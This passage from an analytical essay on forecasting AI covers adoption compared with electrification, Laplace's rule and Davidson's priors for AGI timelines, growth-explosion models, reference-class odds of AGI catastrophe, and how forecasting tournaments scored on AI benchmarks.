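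Wright's law also needs a measure of cumulative output, which for AI could be something such as chips made, tokens sold or research done. In 2015 Brundage suggested measuring effort by funding or years of research, adjusted for quality, and treating computer hardware as a separate variable. Brundage cited a study of several fields in which better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as faster hardware. A cost curve plotted against chips alone would leave out that contribution.

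Prices can also fall faster than costs if companies sell at a loss to win customers. And the hardest work can stay expensive even as last year's performance becomes cheap, as GPT-6 Astra's expensive attempts at the Erdős problems show. Forecasters should track the price of a fixed level of ability to predict how widely AI will spread, and the cost of the best results to predict new discoveries.

### New equipment and old organisations

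Electrification was slow partly because every factory had to buy equipment and often rebuild around it. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot immediately, and the company that runs it can improve it overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access removes one obstacle, but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still have to change their habits.

Their own evidence suggests that the difference can be larger. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5 with a feature that automatically chose when to use a reasoning model, and use of these models rose dramatically. Adoption had been slow because users had to choose the models from a menu that most never touched, and OpenAI could change that for everyone at once, whereas an electric motor stayed the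 same after a factory bought it. The basic Bass model also treats adoption as a single decision about an unchanging product, so it can't represent someone who started with a weak chatbot in 2023 and now has a far more capable one without deciding to switch.

The comparison with electricity is more convincing for organisations. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Besides replacing the software, agencies have to agree on new procedures and prove that they are safe.

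Radiology is a similar case. About ten years ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. He has since withdrawn the prediction. Ethan Zuckerman notes in Prospect that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. The clinic adopted AI rapidly without the job losses that Hinton had inferred from AI's expected ability, though one hospital's experience isn't enough to predict what will happen to the profession.

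AI might eventually do some of the reorganising itself, which electric motors could not. An agent that can redesign a company's accounts department could shorten the kind of trial and error that took factory owners decades. It would speed up adoption much less in hospitals and air traffic control if most of the delay there comes from getting regulators, insurers and staff to agree to the change.

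## Can the history of inventions give odds for human-level AI?

Nobody has built AGI, so forecasters have no data on it comparable to the user counts available for AI adoption. But they know roughly how long people have been trying to build it, and they can use an old rule to turn that run of failures into a probability.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the last $N$ days. He assumed that the daily chance of a sunrise is fixed but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then $(N+1)/(N+2)$. You get the same result by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of days with a sunrise.

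Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 they had gone 64 years without building AGI. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to this record gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year, and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

The reasoning behind that figure is obviously wrong, even though the figure itself isn't. Someone applying the rule at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so quickly. The answer also depends on the unit of time. The ten-year figure is 83% if each attempt lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. Because the rule starts out so optimistic, only the count of failures lowers the estimate for 2036.

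### Four inputs

In 2021 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published an attempt to repair the rule. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort was going into AI each year, and that AGI had not arrived. The aim is a prior, meaning a probability to hold before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson keeps Laplace's structure but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

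- The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first attempt succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at one half.
- The number of virtual successes, the imaginary successes added to the record, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that first guess. More of them make each failure count for less.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial can be a year, or some amount of research or computation.

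If the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and there are $v$ virtual successes, then after $n$ failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Suppose the first trial has a 1 in 100 chance of success. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. Davidson prefers to use between a half and one virtual success.

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson uses four reference classes to set it.

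| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build | at least 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300; optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 | somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 on stricter assumptions | weakly |
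| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | least |

The first class has 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. All of them are successes, so they make research look easier than it is. Davidson tries to correct for that with a cautious estimate. The third class is a check on the method. If the same reasoning, applied to everything researchers are now attempting, implied a great many world-changing inventions every decade, the first-trial probability would have to be lower.

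The data on conjectures are the best, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. The rate at which conjectures were resolved also comes from a time when people did the proving. AI models have since solved some of Erdős's open problems, so that rate may already be out of date.

Davidson settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the best guess, and calls all four arguments fairly weak. With one virtual success, 1 in 300 gives a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of research and an even chance within 299 years.

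### From 1 in 300 to 4%

With one virtual success, the chance of failing again after $n$ failures is $(N+n-1)/(N+n)$. Multiplying these fractions for the next $m$ trials cancels almost everything, and the chance of at least one success is

$$\frac{m}{N + n + m - 1}$$

For yearly trials from 1956, $N$ is 300, $n$ is 64 and $m$ is 16, the number of years from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036. The result is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule is the same formula with $N$ equal to 2, which gives 16/81, or 20%.

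Under the formula, past failures matter little when the first guess is low. Without any failures, the chance of success within 16 years would have been 5.1%, and 64 years of failure lowered it by less than one percentage point. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lowered it from 94% to 20%. So someone who argues that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for decades is relying mostly on a prior belief that it would be very hard.

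For the same reason, the start date makes little difference. Counting from 2000 raises the estimate to 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2% if every year counts equally. But technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, and when Davidson gives those years less weight, the estimate is about 3%.

A different first guess changes the result much more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, notes how heavily the framework depends on this subjective choice. Davidson thinks a reasonable person's guess could differ by a factor of three in either direction, and the formula then gives results from 1.6% to 8.9%.

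### Counting researchers or computation

Thousands of people working on AI for a year make a bigger attempt than a few dozen do, so Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have put into AI. American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year, while AI research, measured by published papers, grew by about 11%. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 years in a typical field, and the 16 years ahead count as about 40, so the same formula gives 40/498, or 8%.

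The third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. Davidson tries four ways of setting the odds, three of them based on comparisons with the human brain or evolution. The results range from 11% to 22% and average about 15%. Falling chip prices and rising budgets produce many trials before 2036. In two of the four versions, failures count only once training has used about as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. Researchers passed that point shortly before 2020, so hardly any failures count.

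To combine the three definitions, Davidson initially weights each at 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then lowers the weight of versions that assigned a high probability to AGI by 2020, because it didn't arrive. His central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1–18%. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the later figures as 13% by 2060 (range 3–25%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5–35%).

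Averaging doesn't settle which definition of a trial is right. Davidson can remove the dependence on units by fixing the chance of success over a long period, say 25% for the first century, so that counting trials in years or months gives the same result. But the choice between years, researchers and computation reflects a real disagreement about what drives progress. The carry-over condition about the horizontal axis applies here too, and the choice nearly quadruples the estimate.

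### Are the trials alike?

Research is not a series of identical attempts. Davidson's basic model assigns the highest chance of success to the first year, but nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many other advances had to come first.

Davidson responds by splitting AGI into independent parts, all of which researchers have to complete. This makes early success very unlikely and moves the probability into later decades. If the chance for the first century stays at 25%, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred.

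The reply works only because the imagined forecaster doesn't know how many parts are left. Laplace's rule gives 20% when one part is missing, but only 4% when two are missing and 0.8% when three are, because researchers have to finish all of them in the same 16 years. Those low figures assume that progress on each part is independent of progress on the others. That is hard to believe of recent AI, since Ho and colleagues could summarise a model's results on dozens of benchmarks fairly well with a single score.

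Davidson argues that other reasonable mathematical models would change the result by less than a factor of two, but admits that the argument is not conclusive. A backtest would be more convincing. Davidson suggests listing the inventions people in 1920 expected to be important and checking what odds the method would have given them, but leaves this for future research.

### The history of economic growth

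A forecaster could also group AGI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, as another acceleration of the world economy. This reference class makes dramatic change in the next few decades look much more likely than Davidson's does.

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) describes two million years of world output with three periods of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. In each period, output grew a few hundredfold, at about a hundred times the rate of the period before. When Hanson wrote, the economy was doubling about every 15 years, so another hundredfold acceleration would cut the doubling time to about 55 days. At the 15-year pace, output takes a little over a century to grow a few hundredfold, and Hanson estimated that the industrial period had already lasted about a century.

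Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new period within the next hundred years. That caution is fair, since three periods contain just two transitions. Hanson's earlier estimate of the next doubling time, in a June 1998 message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, was between one month and four years, while the paper's estimate is in days.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaces the separate periods with one continuous process. Its core is the equation

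$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}$$

where $y$ is world output, $s$ sets the speed and $B$ sets how much the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman estimates 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. If one doubling took 20 years, the next would take about 14 and the one after that about 9. Infinitely many doublings, counting the first, would fit into about 63 years, which means that output becomes infinite on a definite date.

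Roodman's full model adds random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention, and puts the median date of the explosion at 2047. It gives a probability of about $10^{-69}$ that the explosion never happens. Nobody should be that sure about the world economy, and the infinite output the model predicts is physically impossible. Roodman suggests treating the result as a sign of where the economy may be heading. Output may grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or the whole system may collapse.

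In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same equation to 2,000 years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. By 2020 it was growing at only about 1% a year, and the date has since passed without the forecast coming true.

The forecast failed because the feedback that had been speeding up growth stopped when birth rates fell. For most of history, a larger economy could feed more people, who had more ideas, which made the economy larger still. If ideas also get harder to find, even steady growth needs an exponentially growing population, so *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* finds it unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880. We can't tell from a fitted curve whether growth will accelerate again. Open Philanthropy notes that each earlier slowdown ended in a burst of innovation, and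 *A note on historical economic growth* adds that the fast modern era could be part of a continuous acceleration or a separate mode of growth.

AI might restart the feedback if companies could use their income to run more digital workers. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. But the explosion would then depend on AI arriving first, so 2047 is not an independent estimate of when AI will arrive. The growth record is better evidence against dismissing AGI on the grounds that it would change the world too much, since the world economy has changed pace that drastically before.

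### Odds of catastrophe

Reference classes can also be used to forecast what AGI would do once it existed. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects several for superhuman AGI. Depending on how one combines them, the estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control range from 5% to 60%.

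| Reference class | Average chance of extinction over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Other species after a more capable species arrives | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% |
| Incidents involving current AI systems | 0.07% |
| Asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and other known threats | 0.005% |

The first row averages very different numbers. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans spread across the world, which suggests 50%. But other apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows they have not driven anything extinct. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6%, and dividing it by the 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. All three figures use the same extinctions and differ only in which animals count as newly intelligent.

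The row for inventions has the same weakness as Laplace's rule. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the estimate comes largely from the imaginary observations the method starts with, here half a catastrophe and half a harmless invention. After seven harmless inventions, the method still gives the eighth a 6% chance of causing extinction.

Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with another class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which comparison someone has to accept to reach a high or low figure. The more weight a forecaster puts on what humans did to other animals, the more worrying AGI looks. Listing the classes helps show where two people disagree, but a range that spans a factor of more than 1,000 won't do much to help them agree.

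### Updating the prior

Davidson deliberately leaves what AI can do out of the estimate and expects readers to adjust for it. Davidson acknowledged that this omission made the near-term odds too high in 2021, because AI was still so far from doing everything people can.

The passing of time without AGI through the end of 2025 lowers Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The extra failures explain little of this drop. In the version with yearly trials, five more failures reduce the annual chance only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369, and the estimate falls from 4.2% to 2.9% mainly because 11 years remain instead of 16.

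Faster growth in effort would raise the estimated probability of human-level AI. If the number of researchers grew by 21% a year instead of 11%, the estimate based on researchers would rise from 8% to 11%. If the largest training run in 2036 cost $100 billion instead of $100 million, the estimate based on computation would rise from 11% to 20%. Davidson counted only human researchers, so someone using the method today would have to decide how to count research done by AI.

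Visible progress is harder to include in these odds. Davidson recommends a different method when progress towards a goal is measurable and fairly steady, as with the number of transistors on a chip. METR's time horizons provide a rate of progress, but there is no agreed horizon at which an AI would count as AGI, so extending the trend doesn't give a date for AGI.

Freitas-Groff suggests adjusting priors through odds, which also works for Davidson's prior. A 4.6% chance is odds of about 1 to 21. Suppose the rise in time horizons from minutes to a working week is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. The odds become 10 to 21, or a chance of about 33%. If the rise is only three times as likely, the chance is 13%, and if thirty times, it is 59%.

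Karnofsky, who was co-head of Open Philanthropy, gave AI that could automate scientific progress about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. He describes Davidson's figures as lower than that "but not much lower", and concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous. Yet by the same arithmetic, going from 13% to 50% takes evidence almost seven times as likely if such AI arrives by 2060 as if it doesn't. For arrival by 2036, going from 4.6% to 50% takes a ratio of about 21. The research groups that in 2026 expected AGI within a few years must believe they have evidence at least that strong, unless they started from a much higher prior.

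## Did the methods of good political forecasters work on AI?

Anyone who starts from a prior such as Davidson's still has to decide how much to adjust it for recent evidence. Some people are much better than others at this kind of judgment, and psychologists have identified them through forecasting tournaments about world politics. Since 2021, researchers have run similar tournaments about AI, with some of the same forecasters.

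### The practice and its record

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock responded by collecting experts' forecasts and scoring them. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament, which Tetlock's team won. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the tournament as evidence that organisers who keep score can find people and methods that substantially beat the baselines.

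The winning practice was to start from a base rate, adjust it in small steps as news came in, and combine many people's forecasts. Suppose forecasters are asked whether a finance minister will leave office within six months, and one in ten comparable ministers does (the numbers here are invented). A forecaster starts at 10%, goes up to 13% after an unpopular budget, and returns to 11% when the prime minister defends the budget. The organisers then take the median of everyone's latest forecast. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* describes a forecaster who works similarly, setting a baseline from historical data and then adjusting it for current influences such as official climate outlooks.

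Combining forecasts improved accuracy even for the best forecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, a 2024 paper, reports error scores for combined forecasts of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters, where zero is perfect. It also warns that superforecasters were about 1.5% of the volunteers, and that tournament questions are much better defined than most real problems.

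Good political forecasters proved their skill mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* quotes Tetlock, who wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could forecast such matters ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast five years ahead. A later study found that experts did fairly well over 25 years, but on variables that change slowly.

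Sempere also worries that forecasters learn to expect little change because doing so usually improves their scores. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, one forecaster might say 2% every year and another 0%. Each year's error is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. After 49 years without a catastrophe, the forecaster who said 0% has the better record, with a total error of 0 compared with 0.02. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, that forecaster's total rises to 1.00, which is only slightly worse than the other's 0.98.

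### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and related subjects, who worked in teams for four months and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each assigned to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

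| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Result on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU, multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

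A year after the gold medal, several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had a median forecast of 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters were closer on both questions because of the same caution that made them less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

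Individuals in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians slightly beat the no-change formula but did not beat trend extrapolation.

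The tournament tested only part of the practice that had succeeded in political forecasting. In IARPA's tournament, people could revise a forecast until the question closed. In this one, revisions ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Institute scored those forecasts up to three years later. The expert figures for AI also call for caution, because only five to nine AI specialists answered some of the AI questions, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023).

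### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had started a smaller contest in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt's group had created one of them, MATH, on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

The forecasters predicted that the score on MATH would be 12.7% in June 2022, but it was 50.3%. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. They also slightly underestimated progress on a video benchmark, but overestimated it on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

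The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model announced on the day the question closed. The record before then was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Extending the trend would not have predicted the jump either, because the record had hardly changed.

The forecasters had predicted a score above 50% on MATH by 2025, which surprised Steinhardt at the time because it seemed too optimistic. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, for a separate forecast of MATH in 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group gave only about a one in four chance of a higher score even in 2026.

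Steinhardt joined in for the second year and did well. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that by June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was slightly better. Steinhardt looked at trends but also listed specific ways to improve a model, such as better prompting and more training data, and estimated how many points each might add. Most of those improvements happened. This approach was the inside view, which Kahneman and Tversky had blamed for many bad forecasts. It worked here, but only one expert was using it, to forecast two benchmarks a year ahead.

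### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who already expected AI to progress quickly did well at forecasting most benchmarks over one year. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

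| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

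While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised three of the starting scores, including FrontierMath's, which rose to 24%. Some people therefore had higher scores to start from than the table shows.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion relied on an August figure for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The outdated baseline explains only part of the miss, because even tripling the correct total gives just $19.2 billion.

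In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd later scored a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

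Todd's own forecasts were faster than most but still underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% a year before that date.

AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium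 Prize problem by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in which AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and most of the misses come from a single burst of progress. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### Were the base rates too slow?

Political forecasters learn on subjects where most things stay the same from month to month. They may have applied base rates from those subjects to AI, where those rates underestimated the pace of change. Superforecasters' record in 2022 partly fits this explanation, since they expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, as generally cautious people would.

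But a forecaster who applied slow base rates everywhere would not have overestimated how cheap hydrogen would get or how fast carbon capture would grow. The hydrogen mistake could have come from comparing hydrogen equipment with solar panels, although this is only a guess at the forecasters' reasoning. Steinhardt's forecasters, too, overestimated one kind of AI progress and underestimated three others.

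The participants' written reasons are more direct evidence. Teams in the 2022 tournament summarized their arguments, and Hadshar collected the summaries. Those expecting AI soon pointed to impressive recent progress, while others replied that this "anchors too much on the recent past" and neglects the longer view. The doubters also argued that larger models might not keep producing better results without new breakthroughs. These arguments are all about AI itself and don't rely on rates of change from politics or economics.

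Forecasters who looked at a long stretch of history did not always predict slow progress. Some on one team looked at 78 years of improvement in data processing and concluded that even a fraction of that pace would bring far more computing power within a couple of decades. The doubters also relied on history, but on different parts of it.

Todd gives the most specific explanation for the early misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the older one, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between. That is close to what Kahneman and Tversky recommended for an uncertain hunch. Todd had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

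A forecast from spring 2026 shows the same preference for AI's older record. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest task, in human time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling time of about 215 days. For the 50% horizon, METR had measured a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

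The evidence supports a narrower version of the explanation. Forecasters did rely on rates of change that were too slow, but they took those rates mostly from AI's own past. Superforecasters may have learned from forecasting politics to expect little change in general, which would explain why they predicted slower progress than the experts did. Their written reasons can't settle whether this happened, because people may not know where their instincts come from, and the arguments they write down may not be what produced their numbers.

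Forecasters sometimes had a more suitable reference class available. A commenter on Steinhardt's first results suggested looking at how scores on earlier benchmarks had changed soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, much as MATH scores did later. This gave a forecaster in 2021 a reason to use a wider range, but it doesn't show how often scores on new benchmarks jump, because the commenter picked the example after seeing the MATH result.

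Forecasters missed partly because they didn't know the latest results. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks some may have run out of time. By the final stage, at least one participant had read about the earlier contest and took it as a "warning to not underestimate future progress". Superforecasters raised their forecasts but still gave what happened only a 9.3% chance. Steinhardt noticed in July 2022 that Hypermind's median MMLU forecast for 2023 was only 72.5%, although combining the strengths of two existing models should already have given 74.2%.

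The Hypermind website may have made the forecasts worse. It limited how wide a range people could enter, and a participant suspected that displaying current scores had led less informed forecasters to lower their forecasts towards those scores. Samotsvety used different software without the limit and its forecasts were still too low, so the website does not fully explain the error.

Some forecasters may also have believed in fast progress but doubted that anyone would achieve and publish a particular result before the deadline. Several people in the AI Digest survey thought companies would hesitate to report high scores on Cybench because strong hacking abilities would attract scrutiny. Others said the benchmark was hard but didn't extrapolate from past scores. Doubts about deadlines can't explain the superforecasters' long-range forecasts, though. Their median date for an AI that could pass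 a demanding two-hour conversation test and three other tests was 2060, while the experts' was 2046.

Bad luck is harder to rule out, because the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were not independent. One wave of better language models could produce all four. But the chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so the superforecasters' probabilities implied at most a 2.3% chance of all four, and the experts' implied at most 8.6%. Luck is also a less convincing explanation because forecasters missed in the same direction in 2022 and again in 2025–26, even if AI Digest's respondents came close on most benchmarks in between.

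Combining forecasts could not correct a mistake that most forecasters shared. During the 2022 tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the spread of AI experts' dates grew by 35%. As the superforecasters came to agree, their errors varied less, so taking the median cancelled out fewer of them, even though the agreement looked like confidence.

### 2027 or 2050?

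Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. In the Institute's spring 2026 survey, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Their habit of revising forecasts as evidence arrives seems to be working, though slowly.

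Respondents to the same survey expected AGI much later. The Institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that chance moves the experts' even-odds date to about 2057, interpolating between the years they gave for 50% and 75%.

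In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published much earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

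Their second milestone requires more skill than the Institute's definition of AGI, so definitions don't explain why their date is earlier. The Institute does require the system to be on sale, affordable and recognised by most of its panel, which could add some years but hardly twenty. Its survey also closed in May, before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof and before METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

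That METR estimate was the Project's most important evidence. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI's help made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They forecast what would come next in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave a date by the end of 2027, while extending researchers' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. They also ran their earlier model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027.

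Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported that the same group's dates had barely changed. The revision that autumn was much larger than the small updates in the political tournaments. It might still be right, since a surprising new measurement can justify a big change. But METR's range for the overall pace was wide, and the estimate concerned one company.

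Past accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement. In its 2022 tournament, the Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk. Sempere notes that the forecasters in Samotsvety expected more dramatic change from AI than those in the tournament, though both groups had good records. The Project's own record is mixed. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later raising the estimate to 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

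The panel's repeated underestimates are a good reason to move its AGI dates earlier, but they don't show how much earlier. The Project's difficulty is deciding how far to trust a few months of unusually fast progress. Kahneman and Tversky's formula would move its forecast part of the way back towards the older trend. Todd adjusted forecasts in this way in early 2025, and progress turned out to be faster than they predicted.

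## How should a forecaster choose between reference classes?

Forecasters who expect AGI in 2027 and those who expect it around 2050 disagree partly about which period of the past to compare the future with. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians have proposed several general rules for choosing a reference class, mostly for subjects other than AI.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

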